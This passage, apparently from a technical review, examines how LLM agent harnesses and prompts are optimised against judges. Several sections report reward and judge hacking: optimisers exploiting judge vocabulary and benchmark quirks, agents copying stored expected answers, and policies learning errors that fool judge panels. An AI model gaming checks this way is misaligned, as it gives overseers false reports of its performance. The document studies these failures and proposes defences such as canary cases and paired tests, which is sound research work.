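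Sometimes a pipeline can locate its weak point without a judge. *Building Agent Harnesses for Scientific Curation from Multimodal Sources* (Zhang and Liu, 2026) describes Beaver, which extracts data from medical papers in four stages. Human experts supplied the correct values, so Beaver can grade each stage and work on the one with the lowest score. An LLM then reads that stage's logs and proposes edits. Beaver also records which passage, table or figure each value came from. Without these records, Beaver's score fell from 81.0 to 70.7. Zhang and Liu think the records make failures easier to debug, but the records may also help the agent extract the right values in the first place, and the ablation can't separate the two effects. The final score covers 23 papers, including the eight used for development.

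None of these experiments tests whether naming the right module helps. Meta-Harness and EMHO vary the information that the optimiser reads, and GEPA does not identify a faulty module. JUDGEFLOW's January ablation is still the closest to such a test, but it lacked a control that chose the module at random, and none of these papers adds one.

The feedback an optimiser receives may also determine which failures it repairs. Tian and colleagues used a similar loop to improve a travel-planning agent built on a 4-billion-parameter model, and the agent's score on held-out tasks rose from 0.16 to 0.30. On the development tasks, the share of runs that got stuck in loops or ran out of steps fell from 64% to 37%, but the share that delivered a poor plan rose from 10% to 28%, as runs that used to get stuck now finished. The report that the optimiser received each round led with figures about checkpoints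 and blocked actions and didn't summarise why plans had lost marks. Tian and colleagues conclude that the loop fixed the failures shown in its reports. The model's ability was probably also a limit, since training the weights of a larger model cut its share of poor plans from about 25% to 5%.

### Gains that come from elsewhere

Even when a log-reading optimiser raises the score, better repairs may not be the reason. Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Delta Attribution*, divide the gain on the search set into three parts:

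- **Extra computation.** They give the original harness as much computation as the new one uses, for instance by running it several times and taking a majority vote, and measure how much it improves.
- **Overfitting.** An LLM agent looks for shortcuts in the new harness that exploit quirks of the benchmark, and a person checks its findings. They disable the shortcuts and measure how far the score falls.
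- **The remainder.** Whatever is left is an upper limit on the improvement that could carry over to other tasks, since some shortcuts may have gone unnoticed.

They applied this to Meta-Harness and two other methods, with 11 models and four benchmarks. In the 21 settings with a statistically significant gain, on average overfitting explained 54% of the gain and extra computation explained 14%.

One benchmark consists of multiple-choice questions in advanced mathematics. In 21 of its 35 search questions, one option is that another option is correct but a stronger result can be proven. That option was the right answer all 21 times. All three methods found this pattern. Meta-Harness wrote code to detect the option, another method made it the default choice, and the third told the model to select it without solving the problem. On the test questions, a small model with its new harness got 53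 of 53 right when the option was present and 22 of 71 when it wasn't.

An optimiser given only a score would have trouble finding this pattern, because the score doesn't show which option was correct. Reading the logs makes both such shortcuts and real faults easier to find. The Meta-Harness and EMHO ablations both use scores from the search set, so part of the advantage they show for full logs could be overfitting. The final Meta-Harness classifier scored 48.6% on test data, against 40.9% for the best hand-designed alternative, so its gain wasn't all overfitting. But that comparison doesn't include the version given only scores.

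On SWE-bench, a set of real programming problems, the remainder was by contrast between 54% and 100% of each significant gain. But two of those five harnesses did worse than the original on held-out problems, so a large remainder does not guarantee that an edit is useful.

Simpler searches can also do as well as more elaborate ones. In the text-classification experiment, Lee, Nair and colleagues gave several optimisers the same number of evaluations. GEPA's median version scored 32.6% and its best 40.2%, while independent rewrites of the starting harness, with no search strategy, scored 34.0% and 44.2%. With full logs, Meta-Harness still scored well above both. Ding and colleagues cite *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026), which found that, with the same budget, evolving a harness doesn't reliably beat sampling several answers in parallel or repeatedly refining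 one.

In *Elicitation or Expansion?*, Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026) used Meta-Harness to optimise a 20-billion-parameter model for predicting criminal charges. On a single attempt, accuracy rose by 25 points. When the original and new harnesses each got 64 attempts per case, the share of cases solved at least once rose by only 3 points, from 53 cases in 100 to 56. The new harness solved 49 of those 53 and seven others. The change mostly made the model more reliable on cases it could already solve sometimes.

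An employee who asks about parental leave once needs that reliability. A company could get some of it from repeated attempts instead, but only if it could recognise the right answer among them.

Gains on hard questions were smaller. Given 128 attempts at each hard question in HotpotQA, the original harness answered 70.7% of them correctly at least once, and two optimised harnesses answered about 71% and 73%. A larger model with the original harness reached 78%.

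Some faults, however, will persist no matter how many attempts are made. One HotpotQA question was about the producer of the film *Blow Out*. The original harness used the question as its second search query and never retrieved the page about the producer, George Litto, in 128 runs. The optimised harness searched for the name it had just found. It retrieved the page in 125 runs and answered correctly in 122.

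## What goes wrong when a system is optimised against a judge

When reference answers decide which edits are kept, as in JUDGEFLOW, blaming the wrong module mainly wastes trials, but it can also leave useless instructions in the prompts. Suppose the judge blames the reader for the retriever's mistakes, and the optimiser adds an instruction for the reader to check the passages twice. The instruction changes nothing, but TEP's rule would keep it because it accepts any edit that doesn't lower the validation score. Prompts grow a great deal under optimisation, though blaming the wrong module is only one possible reason. *PrefPO* (Singhal, Tambwekar and Maamari, 2026) reports that TextGrad's prompts grew to as much as 14.7 times their original length, and that 34% of the text in MIPROv2's prompts was repetitive.

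Judge hacking becomes possible when a system uses a judge's rating to choose which edits to keep. A company may have to accept that risk for qualities such as tone, which rarely have reference answers.

### The gap between the judged score and the true one

Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, describes the problem with two averages. Let $J(S)$ be the average true score of a system $S$, and $\hat{J}(S)$ the average score that the judge gives it on the same scale. The gap is

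$$g(S) = \hat{J}(S) - J(S)$$

The true score is an ideal, which researchers approximate with hidden tests or expert reviews.

An error in the judge's scores does no harm if it is the same for every output. Suppose the judge rates every reply about parental leave 0.2 too high. The replies keep their order, so an optimiser that picks the highest-rated one still picks the best. But if the judge adds 0.2 only to replies that cite a policy number, a wrong reply that cites one can outscore a correct reply that doesn't.

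Perhaps the simplest form of optimisation is best-of-$n$ selection, which draws $n$ outputs and returns the one that the judge rates highest. Wahi uses a known limit on how far this can shift a system's outputs. Let $D_n$ be the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the selected outputs from the original ones, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Then

$$D_n \leq \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

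The limit is 1.2 for eight draws and 3.6 for a hundred. A limited shift can expose only a limited amount of new judge error. If the judge's errors all lie within a range of width $M$, and $g_n$ is the gap after selection from $n$ draws,

$$|g_n - g_1| \leq M\sqrt{D_n / 2}$$

If the error is constant, $M = 0$ and the gap can't grow. If the errors range from −0.1 to +0.1, $M = 0.2$ and eight draws can widen the gap by at most about 0.16.

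This is a worst case, and the actual damage depends on which outputs the judge overrates. Wahi illustrates this with a system that has only five possible outputs. The best has a true score of 0.9 and a judged score of 0.8. Two rare outputs, which together make up 4% of what the system produces, have true scores of 0.4 and 0.1, but the judge gives them 0.92 and 1. These values imply the following averages:

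| Outputs drawn | Judged score | True score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| 8 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| 100 | 0.95 | 0.29 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Selection helps at first because the judge correctly scores the best output above the common poor ones. With more draws, the two overrated outputs appear more often and are selected. In a second version of the example, the judge instead overrates the most common output, which is worthless. Selecting from just two draws then lowers the true score from 0.31 to 0.18, so even a little optimisation can do harm.

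The first pattern has been known since 2022, when Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that optimising models against a learned reward model kept raising the reward after an independent measure of quality had begun to fall. In 2024, two groups showed that feedback loops can produce reward hacking in context, without any change to a model's weights.

### Four incidents in production

The same author ran prompt optimisers in a company for several months. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, reports what went wrong on ten sets of test cases, nine involving contracts and compliance documents and one involving code quality. In each of these four incidents, the measured result looked better than the real one:

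| Incident | Measured result | Reality | What failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The optimiser adopted the judge's vocabulary | Pass rate for reasoning rose from 23.1% to 80.0% | The agent was no better at finding defects | The judge, and the optimiser exploited it |
| A label was the wrong way round | Agreement with the labels improved | The optimiser deleted correct tax rules | The label |
| A judge's prompt lost its scoring rubric | Average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 | The judge had nothing to grade against | The harness |
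| Agents found stored answers | 100% of 47 cases passed | 68.1% passed in a clean run | The harness, and the agents exploited it |

In the first incident, the judge compared an agent's explanations with reference explanations and gave too much credit for certain terms. The optimiser instructed the agent to begin every explanation with a standard preamble full of those terms. The earlier edits had given no sign of this weakness.

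The wrong label came from a program that turned reviewers' comments into reference answers. When the program couldn't find a particular piece of text, it marked the contract clause as compliant, whatever the reviewer had written. One agreement lacked mandatory tax clauses, and the agent correctly said so. The judge followed the label and counted this as a false alarm, and the optimiser removed the rules that had led the agent to the right answer.

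In the third incident, the optimiser was meant to bring a judge's ratings of code closer to reference ratings on a five-point scale. It replaced the rubric with a placeholder, and the judge's replies no longer contained ratings. The harness recorded each missing rating as a 3. The reference ratings were closer to 3 than to the original judge's 4s and 5s, so the broken prompt had a lower error than the original. Wahi says that only a human audit caught this, but the paper also counts it among the cases that automatic checks rejected.

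Agents could read files, and their workspace still held results from earlier runs, including the expected answers. The agents copied these stored answers, which fooled neither the judge nor the optimiser. They scored 100% on all six sets of cases where this happened, while clean runs scored between 35.3% and 88.9%. A mistake in the test set exposed the copying. One case required the agent to report an ordinary full stop as a serious violation, which no agent would do without copying the answer, and the agents passed it.

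Wahi also lists less dramatic errors that could steer an optimiser. One judge scored a service that never released its memory 4 out of 5 for robustness, while a human expert scored it 1. The judge also called code defensive when it silently discarded errors. Another judge failed an agent for reporting an illegal 36-month contract term instead of a stray semicolon. Harness errors that penalise good work, such as a scoring script crashing because correct findings arrived in a list, can lead the optimiser to discard a useful edit.

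### Six rounds of tuning a judge

Wahi tried to improve the code-quality judge by changing its instructions over six rounds, and counted how often its ratings exactly matched the reference ratings for 54 code repositories. The original instructions produced 25 matches. Four rounds of changes to the rubric, including stricter definitions and caps on the score for particular defects, produced between 23 and 25. In the sixth round, Wahi left the rubric alone and made the judge write its reasons before its score. This produced 28 matches, and the average error fell from 0.72 to 0.57.

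Wahi concludes that constraints on the form of the output work better than advice about what to value. That may be right, but the improvement was only from 25 to 28. Rules about memory leaks would help only on repositories that have them, so they might be useful without raising the average much. Tuning on a small subset was also misleading, since one prompt reached 80% agreement there but 52% on all 54 repositories.

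All these results come from single runs with one family of models. The test sets had 9 to 100 cases, and most had fewer than 20. A model calibrated on human ratings supplied the reference ratings for 39 of the 54 repositories. The incidents are good evidence that such failures happen, but not of how often they happen.

### Errors that convince other judges

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, produced judge hacking under controlled conditions. A small Qwen3 model answered GSM8K problems, judged its own answers without seeing the correct ones, and was then trained to favour the kind it had accepted. A required answer format left little room for reasoning, which kept accuracy low. The judge's acceptance rate rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy, measured against hidden reference answers, stayed at about 20%. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, the acceptance rate did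 not diverge from accuracy.

The gap follows from two kinds of error. If $A$ is the share of answers that are correct, $F$ the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, and $R$ the share of correct answers that it rejects, then

$$\text{gap} = (1 - A)F - AR \leq 1 - A$$

A system that is right 20% of the time can therefore have a gap of up to 80 points. The pipeline in the running example succeeds in 72.9% of runs, so its gap can be at most 27.1 points unless optimisation makes it less accurate. Zhou's models fit this pattern. When they could reason normally, they were right 76% to 88% of the time, and the gap was about 9 to 13 points.

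Adding judges did not solve the problem. Zhou had models from three families check the answers and counted an answer as accepted only if all three judged it correct. This panel accepted 44% of wrong answers before training and 55% afterwards. The model had learned to make mistakes that looked plausible to judges it had never trained against.

The share of wrong answers accepted fell from 71.9% to 1.2% when the judge had to commit to its own answer first and accept the given answer only if the two matched. Telling the judge to recompute the problem wasn't enough, because the given answer could still influence it.

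### A bug that the judge praised

In *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, Gozel (2026) tested that procedure on code. In each of 12 rounds, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote eight solutions to a small Python task, and the best two served as starting points for the next round. Half of each solution's score came from visible tests and half from Claude Opus 4.8, which used a widely available judging template called G-Eval. Hidden tests measured whether each solution was correct.

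One task was to merge number ranges that overlap or touch. Of the 96 solutions in each of two runs, 90 in one and 93 in the other scored at least 0.8 but failed the hidden tests. The winning solution merged the range 1–2 with 3–4, although the task did not call for that. The judge described what the faulty line did and gave it as a reason for full marks. The correct and faulty versions gave the same results on all the visible tests.

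The gap was already there in the first round, so the search preserved a mistake that the generator and the judge shared from the start. When the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 was the judge, it overrated only 4 of 96 solutions, and the run ended with correct code. Gozel also asked both judges to write the function themselves. Haiku succeeded in all three attempts, while Opus, the more capable model but the worse judge of this task, succeeded in one of three.

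When Opus, the judge, had to commit to its own solution first, the number of overrated solutions fell to zero in both runs. But on a task about parsing durations, the number rose from 37 and 41 to 50 and 75. Opus's own solution to that task was wrong, and the procedure had made it the target of the search. In one run, the search settled on code that passed exactly the same share of hidden tests as Opus's solution.

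In the running example, a judge that worked out its own answer from an outdated leave policy would likewise approve a reader that repeated the old figure. Qualities such as tone may have no single answer for the judge to commit to.

Gozel's evidence comes from four small tasks, and the generator wrote correct code from the start on two of them. Gozel is founding a company that assesses automated judges, but has published the test suites and run records. A separate check of eight popular evaluation frameworks found 24 default configurations where the procedure could apply, and none used it.

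### Does a stronger judge slow the hacking?

Given how much judges differ, a developer might choose one that is far more capable than the system it grades. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, tested whether this is safe, using reinforcement learning on GSM8K. The models being trained, called policies, had 0.5 or 1.5 billion parameters. The reward came from zero-shot LLM judges, which had no examples or special training for the task. Each judge saw the problem and the solution, but no reference answer, and decided whether the final answer was correct.

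Wang tried 12 combinations of policy and judge. Judges came to accept more of the policy's solutions in all 11 combinations for which Wang recorded acceptance, but average accuracy on held-out problems never rose by more than 4 points. The smaller policy's accuracy fell from 33% to 9% with one of the two weakest judges and to 2% with the other. The wrong solutions that judges accepted were usually fluent and contained an ordinary error. In one, every step was right except the last, which added 5, 8 and 28 to get 31 instead of 41.

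In a control that rewarded correct answers instead, the larger policy gained 5.4 points (95% interval 1.3 to 9.6), so the judges had caused its lack of progress. The smaller policy showed no clear gain even in the control, so its flat accuracy under the judges may have had another cause.

Wang found that hacking tended to be shallower when the judge was better at telling right answers from wrong ones before training (correlation −0.69, with an interval from −0.94 to −0.14). In two comparisons that Wang had specified in advance, the judge with the larger lead over the policy was fooled sooner, in one case 3.5 times sooner, contrary to the theory that a larger lead slows hacking. With only 12 combinations, though, the data can't formally separate the judge's ability from its lead. Only one judge was smaller than its policy, so the experiments hardly test the case in which the policy is the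 stronger model.

Better judges did not prevent hacking either. The best one accepted 16% and 22% of the two policies' wrong answers at the start and about half later in training. The other judges were accepting between 76% and 99% by the end. Size alone also predicted poorly how well a judge resisted hacking, since judges of 7 to 8 billion parameters from three model families differed widely.

Accurate judgments don't ensure that a system learns from them. In *S³Gym* (2026), agents played text-based games, scored their own moves and reused that experience. The accuracy of their scores had almost no correlation (−0.01) with how much they improved afterwards.

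### Which flaws an optimiser finds first

A judge may have many flaws that no optimiser ever exploits. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, show that the first one to be exploited depends on the policy as well as the judge. They looked at 14 kinds of empty answer, such as a bare claim to be correct. Several judges accepted some of these even though they could compare the answer with a reference. For each kind, the researchers calculated its exposure, the expected number of accepted responses per training step:

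$$\text{exposure} = 256 \times p \times f$$

where 256 is the number of responses in a step, $p$ is the share of the policy's responses that are of this kind, and $f$ is the share of such responses that the judge accepts. Suppose one kind makes up 4% of responses and the judge accepts 30% of them. Its exposure is about 3.1. Another kind that the judge accepts 90% of the time, but that makes up only 0.3% of responses, has an exposure of 0.7. The policy should find the first one sooner, although the second is the worse flaw in the judge.

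Exploitation occurred in 12 of the 36 main training runs. The kind of answer with the highest exposure came first in all 12, while the kind the judge accepted most often came first in only six. The researchers then recorded predictions before ten further runs and were right about nine.

These results required planting the empty answers in the policy's earlier training. Without planting, the policy produced such answers only 19 times in about 175,000 responses, and the runs showed no exploitation. Exposure predicts only which flaw appears first. In several runs, an answer that the judge accepted more readily took over later.

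All the exploitation occurred on hard problems. The training method compares each response with other responses to the same problem, and few responses to hard problems earn a reward. An accepted empty answer therefore had about 2.6 times as much influence on training for hard problems as for easy ones.

No one has tested this formula on an optimiser that edits prompts. By analogy, a developer should consider which bad edits the optimiser is likely to write, as well as which ones the judge would approve.

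### A judge that preferred the second video

In *Reels-RSI* (Lin, 2026), an agent makes short explainer videos by writing code, and an optimiser rewrites the handbook that the agent follows. To test a new handbook, the system makes videos on the same topics with the old and new versions, and an LLM judge compares each pair without knowing which handbook was used for which video. In the first round, the judge preferred the videos made with the new handbook in 11 of 12 votes on the training topics and 8 of 12 on held-out topics.

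When Lin repeated the judging, the judge chose whichever video was shown second 81% of the time. Two other models did so 67% and 62% of the time. The system took three votes per topic and alternated the order, which put the new version second in two of them. If the two versions were equally good and the votes independent, a judge that chose the second video 81% of the time would still give the new version a majority on about 71% of topics.

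In the repeated judging, the new version of the handbook won all 48 votes in which it came second and 14 of 24 in which it came first. Holding equal numbers of votes in each order would not have fixed this, because both versions would have collected nearly automatic wins. Lin now counts a version's votes only when it appeared first. The new handbook still passes under that rule, with five topics won and three tied, but there is no statistically clear evidence that it is better.

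The judge preferred the new version on every topic, but it also missed a loss of content. It received still images and a summary of each video, not the full script. Lin read all 16 scripts and found that the new versions had dropped 13 facts and added six. For example, the new video about tides no longer explained why high tides come about 12 hours and 25 minutes apart.

### Hacking through text and through weights

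Training and prompt editing can exploit the same flaws in a judge, but a prompt edit is easier to inspect afterwards. It changes a few lines that anyone can read, compare with the old version and undo, whereas training spreads the change over many weights that are hard to interpret.

People can catch some hacking of the judge by reading the edits. One edit to Lin's handbook contained an instruction for the agent to make the picture differ at 30%, 60% and 92% of the way through a scene, which is when the judge saw still images. A person spotted this and rewrote the instruction.

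Singhal and colleagues looked more systematically for this kind of edit, which they call prompt hacking. An LLM flagged 86% of TextGrad's prompts as gaming the evaluation criteria rather than meeting them, compared with 37% of the prompts from their own method. The comparison relies on an LLM judge, and the researchers have an interest in the result, but even 37% is high.

The effect of an edit is hard to predict from its wording. Wahi describes an agent that kept trying to open files it couldn't access, which caused four test cases to time out. Adding an instruction not to do this below an existing instruction to read a file fixed two of them. Putting similar wording at the top of the section, with a statement that it took priority, fixed all four. In the same system, an LLM reviewer approved six edits that then lowered the pass rate, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%.

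Wahi points out in the framework paper that limiting an edit's length doesn't limit its effect either. One short instruction can change every later answer, while a long one may change almost nothing. The bound on the gap depends on how far the outputs move, so counting edited words can't replace measuring that movement.

The text of an edit may reveal little about its effects, as the facts missing from Lin's videos show. The three edits in that round concerned the size and motion of images, recipes for showing how things work, and the legibility of worked problems, and none included an instruction to the agent to leave anything out.

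## Deciding which edits to keep

A developer has to test an edit before keeping it, since reading it is not enough. After the incidents in production, Wahi adopted PROCTOR, which runs every proposed prompt edit through the same series of checks. LLMs diagnose the failures, write the edits and review them, but they cannot change the prompt themselves, and simple rules can overrule the LLM reviewer.

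### One edit's path through PROCTOR

A coordinating agent runs the tests, stores the files and applies the edits. It calls on a diagnosing judge, an optimiser and a reviewer, all of them LLMs without tools that start each round with no memory of the last. Suppose they are working on the reader's prompt after the parental-leave failure:

1. **Diagnosis.** The diagnosing judge reads the prompt and the failed training cases, and reports that the reader overlooked a figure in the passages. It may not suggest new wording.
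2. **Draft.** The optimiser turns the diagnosis into a small patch, such as an instruction to quote the relevant sentence before answering.
3. **Mechanical checks.** Fixed rules reject a patch that adds more than one example, makes more than two edits to the instructions, or tells the module to open files or run commands. They also reject a patch that breaks the prompt's format or changes the output it requires.
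4. **Review.** The reviewer considers whether the patch would help with unseen cases, fits the rest of the prompt, is concise, and asks for something the module can do.
5. **Application and retest.** The coordinator applies the patch and reruns the training cases.
6. **Retention or rollback.** The patch stays if the pass rate has not fallen. Otherwise the diagnosing judge examines the newly failed cases, and the optimiser gets up to three attempts at a repair before the coordinator restores the old prompt.

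In symbols, PROCTOR keeps a patch $p$ to the prompt $S$ only if

$$M(p) = 1, \quad T(p) = 1 \quad \text{and} \quad R(S \oplus p) \geq R(S)$$

where $M$ is 1 if the patch passes every mechanical check, $T$ is 1 if the reviewer approves it, $S \oplus p$ is the patched prompt and $R$ is the pass rate on the training cases. The reviewer can't rescue a patch that failed a mechanical check. This order also puts the cheap checks first. In one run on 100 cases, the three LLMs used about 15,000 tokens, while running the cases used about 45 million.

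The reviewer handles questions that fixed rules can't settle. Suppose the patch told the reader that new staff get 90 days of leave. The same wording could add real knowledge, if the figure came from the leave policy, or only supply a memorised test answer, if the optimiser had inferred it from the reference answers.

No role in PROCTOR both proposes and applies an edit, because an optimiser that could approve its own work would tend to approve whatever scores well. Separating diagnosis from drafting also keeps the optimiser from inventing a diagnosis to justify an edit it had already chosen. Ren and colleagues likewise warn that an agent that both proposes and accepts updates ends up in a self-confirming loop. However, the separation is weaker than it looks, because all of PROCTOR's roles use models from one family and may share blind spots. Wahi's paper doesn't compare PROCTOR with a version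 that combines the roles.

### Thirteen interventions in about 50 rounds

Wahi recorded 13 rejections or reversions in roughly 50 rounds, spread over ten sets of cases:

| What triggered it | Count |
|---|---|
| The pass rate fell after the coordinator applied the edit | 6 |
| The patch told the module to read files or run commands | 3 |
| The patch added too many examples | 2 |
| The patch replaced a scoring rubric with a placeholder | 1 |
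| The system passed a case that no honest system could pass | 1 |

The six falls are the most informative because they came from edits the reviewer had approved. If each round tested one approved edit, about one in eight made the system worse. The largest fall, from 88.9% to 33.3%, is consistent with a drop from eight passes to three on nine cases. Rerunning an unchanged system typically moved the result by at most one case, so chance is unlikely to explain that fall, though it might explain smaller ones.

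The other rows are weaker evidence. Both patches with too many examples arose because the optimiser's instructions allowed three examples and the mechanical check allowed only one. The record also counts only what the checks caught, so it can't show how many harmful edits passed.

The last row refers to the impossible test case that exposed agents copying stored answers. That case was an accident, but Wahi now recommends planting such cases and calls them canaries. For example, a company could add a question about parental leave in its Atlantis office, with a reference answer of 217 days. The documents mention no such office, so a system that replies "217 days" must have seen the answer.

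A planted case can reveal a leak that nobody had thought of, because it detects the copied answer regardless of how it was copied. It can't reveal that a judge gives too much credit for jargon, and an agent that copied only some of the answers might go undetected. The developer should keep the planted case away from the optimiser. A system that doesn't copy answers always fails the case, and an optimiser that saw it among the failures might write a rule to pass it.

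### What 19 held-out cases can show

PROCTOR decides whether to keep an edit using training cases, which the diagnosing judge and the optimiser have seen. To watch for overfitting, the coordinator sets some cases aside at the start and reads only their overall pass rate. It warns if the training pass rate rises and the held-out pass rate doesn't. It skips this check for sets of fewer than 20 cases, which includes most of Wahi's.

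The largest set had 81 training cases and 19 held-out ones. In one run, the training pass rate rose by 11.1 points and the held-out rate by 10.5. Wahi argues that such similar gains are unlikely to be a coincidence. This is the only run for which Wahi defends a claim about generalisation.

These gains amount to nine cases out of 81 and two out of 19. Suppose the edits fixed two held-out cases and broke none. If edits were equally likely to fix or break each case they affected, both changes would go in the same direction half the time, so a two-sided sign test gives

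$$p = 2 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^2 = 0.5$$

If the edits had instead fixed three cases and broken one, $p$ would be even higher, at about 0.63.

The close match between the percentages adds little evidence. With 19 cases, the pass rate can change only in steps of 5.3 points, so 10.5 is the closest possible gain to 11.1. If the edits fixed 11.1% of all cases and broke none, they would fix exactly two of 19 about 28% of the time. If they fixed only 5%, this would happen about 18% of the time, so the result barely favours the larger effect.

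Wahi's argument is still partly convincing. Reruns seldom changed a result by more than one case, so the edits probably did fix those two held-out cases. But two fixes are too few to show whether the edits help more new cases than they harm. The training gain can't show this either, because the training cases shaped the edits. To reach $p < 0.05$ on 19 cases, the edits would have had to fix six and break none, a gain of 32 points.

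The number of cases needed to detect a smaller gain depends on how many the edit breaks. Let $f$ be the share of cases it fixes, $b$ the share it breaks and $g = f - b$ the gain. So, Liu and Long (2026), in *Masked Erosion*, measure an edit's effect on $n$ cases as $z = g\sqrt{n}/\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the change per case. For an 80% chance of detecting the gain with a two-sided test at the 5% level, this gives roughly

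$$n \approx (1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times \frac{f + b - g^2}{g^2}$$

Detecting a five-point gain takes about 150 cases if the edit fixes 5% of them and breaks none, and about 460 if it fixes 10% and breaks 5%. Both figures assume that the old and new versions run on the same cases.

### Counting fixes and breakages

PROCTOR compares only pass rates, so it would keep an edit that fixed five cases and broke five others. *SAGE* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) compares the two versions case by case and keeps an edit only if its fixes clearly outnumber its breakages. Five fixes and three breakages would not be enough, because luck would produce a result at least that good 36% of the time. Eight fixes and no breakages would pass, because luck would produce that result only 0.4% of the time. The method can also give a breakage more weight than a fix.

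They tested this rule on five benchmarks with four models. When the optimiser kept any edit that raised the average, accepted edits broke between 2.4% and 45.6% of the cases the system had already solved. With SAGE the range was 0% to 5.1%, and final scores were 8.7 points higher on average. Some of those breakages may have been ordinary variation between runs. The test also controls the error only within each comparison, but the search reuses the same validation cases across many edits.

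A strict test on a small batch also discards good edits. With 40 cases, the paired test used by So and colleagues accepted a real gain of 7.5 points only 8% of the time. A rule that keeps any edit that increases the number of solved cases accepted that gain 96% of the time, but it also accepted 36% of edits that had no real effect.

A developer can accept edits leniently during the search if the final test uses cases that did not influence any earlier decision. *AgentDevel* (2026) reserves its test set for a single evaluation at the end. The system in *From General Agents to RCA Experts* (2026) draws a new held-out sample before each round, so the optimiser can't gradually adapt to a fixed one. But when an edit fails, the system shows the optimiser the failing cases and lets it try again. If those cases come from the held-out sample, they are no longer held out for the next attempt.

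Testing an edit on new cases can reverse the decision to keep it. In *Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (2026), an agent revised itself overnight and tested its own edits. On all nights but one, its apparent gains stayed within two standard errors, tests on reserved tasks did not confirm them, and the agent withdrew the edits.

### Who should report the result

A judge whose ratings decided which edits to keep should not also be used to measure how much the system improved. Selecting edits by those ratings favours whatever the judge overrates, so its final rating will probably be too high. Testing on new cases corrects for edits that scored well by luck, but not for the judge's bias. If the judge gives extra credit to answers that cite a policy number, it will do so on new questions too.

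Ren and colleagues therefore recommend a different judge for the final report, such as a more capable model or one with a different rubric. They also recommend repeating the evaluation and checking the judge on cases that have ground truth or a human verdict. In the running example, someone from HR could check a sample of replies from the old and new versions without knowing which version produced each reply.

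A second judge with the same biases would report the same false improvement. Judges share many errors even before anyone optimises against them. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine LLM judges were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, although independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The paper converts the overlap into an effective number of independent judges,

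$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k - 1)\phi}$$

where $k$ is the number of judges and $\phi$ is the average correlation between the errors of two judges. With $k = 9$ and $\phi = 0.39$, the panel was worth about 2.2 independent judges. At that correlation, even an unlimited number would be worth only $1/\phi$, or about 2.6.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) calculates that ten judges who all agreed provided only as much evidence as about 3.5 independent ones. Choosing models from different developers may not fix this. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports that mixing model families did not make errors independent when the judges shared a prompt, and that more accurate judges were less biased but still biased. All three models that judged Lin's videos, for instance, tended to prefer whichever came second. Checking against a person's judgment or a measured outcome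 is more likely to reveal such an error than adding another LLM with similar instructions.

### Deciding whether the model should change at all

Before testing an edit, a system can check whether it is changing the right thing. *CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes a customer-service system for a food-delivery company operating in seven regions. The company wanted to replace GPT-5.4 with its own 31-billion-parameter model. CARE retrains that model only on failures it attributes to the model.

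An external LLM looks for faults in live conversations without knowing which model version produced them, and an independent reviewer challenges its findings. The reviewer can confirm a fault, call the behaviour correct, or declare the evidence inconclusive. CARE then sends each confirmed failure to one of five destinations:

- If the model made the mistake, the case goes into the training data.
- If the instructions were wrong or unclear, their owners revise them.
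- If a tool or the surrounding code failed, engineers repair it.
- If the judge was wrong, they recalibrate it and discard its verdict.
- If a timeout or a missing file caused the problem, operations staff deal with it and nobody records a fault in the model.

One conversation shows why this step is needed. A customer asked about an order from one restaurant, and the model reported on an older order from another. Even after the customer corrected it, the next order card showed the old order. The inspection confirmed a fault, but the tool that identifies the customer's order had also kept returning the old one. Retraining the model on this case could teach it to work around a broken tool.

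Where possible, CARE replays such a failure, changing only the model, the instructions or the tools each time. DoVer also reruns failures, but it changes only the messages between agents. If the replay doesn't isolate a cause, CARE can record several causes or "unknown" and hold the case back from training. JUDGEFLOW doesn't have this option because it forces a ranking.

A new version of the model must then match or beat the deployed one on

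$$\text{score} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\text{simulated cases passed} + (100 - \text{cases with a confirmed fault})\big]$$

with both terms as percentages. The simulation checks what the agent actually did, for example whether it issued a refund. The same inspection procedure that finds faults in live conversations then examines the simulated ones. A version that passes serves some real customers alongside GPT-5.4, and a person must approve its release.

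| Version | Simulated cases passed | Cases with a confirmed fault | Customer satisfaction relative to GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first round | 93.0% | 6.4% | −4.6 points |
| After three rounds | 95.3% | 4.5% | −3.1 points |
| After four rounds | 95.2% | 4.1% | +0.3 points |
| After five rounds | 94.1% | 2.0% | +1.7 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 96.8% | 4.6% | – |

The last two differences in satisfaction are not statistically significant ($p$ = 0.85 and 0.47), so the company's model is about as good as GPT-5.4 but not clearly better. Matching GPT-5.4 is still valuable, because replacing it completely would cut the cost per service order by about 70%.

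The fall in confirmed faults is harder to interpret. The test cases are separate from the training failures, but the inspection procedure that selected those failures also measures the improvement, an arrangement Ren and colleagues warn against. In the fifth round, the number of faulty cases fell from 23 to 11 out of 559, but the simulation recorded six fewer passes. The combined score still rose, so the new version qualified. *Self-Harness* (2026) is stricter and rejects an edit that gains on one set of cases by losing on another. Applied to CARE's two measures, that rule would have excluded the fifth version.

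One experiment shows why CARE needs both measures. A different training method produced a model that handed customers to human staff in its first reply. Only 1.9% of its conversations had a confirmed fault, slightly fewer than for the version the company deployed. But it passed just 15.1% of the simulated cases, so the combined score revealed the problem.

Jiang and colleagues don't report how often CARE assigned failures to the right cause. They also don't compare CARE with a variant that trained on every failure, so we can't tell from the results how much sorting the failures contributed. Engineers also changed the surrounding code between versions, which makes it harder to attribute the trend across versions to training.

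### What still gets through

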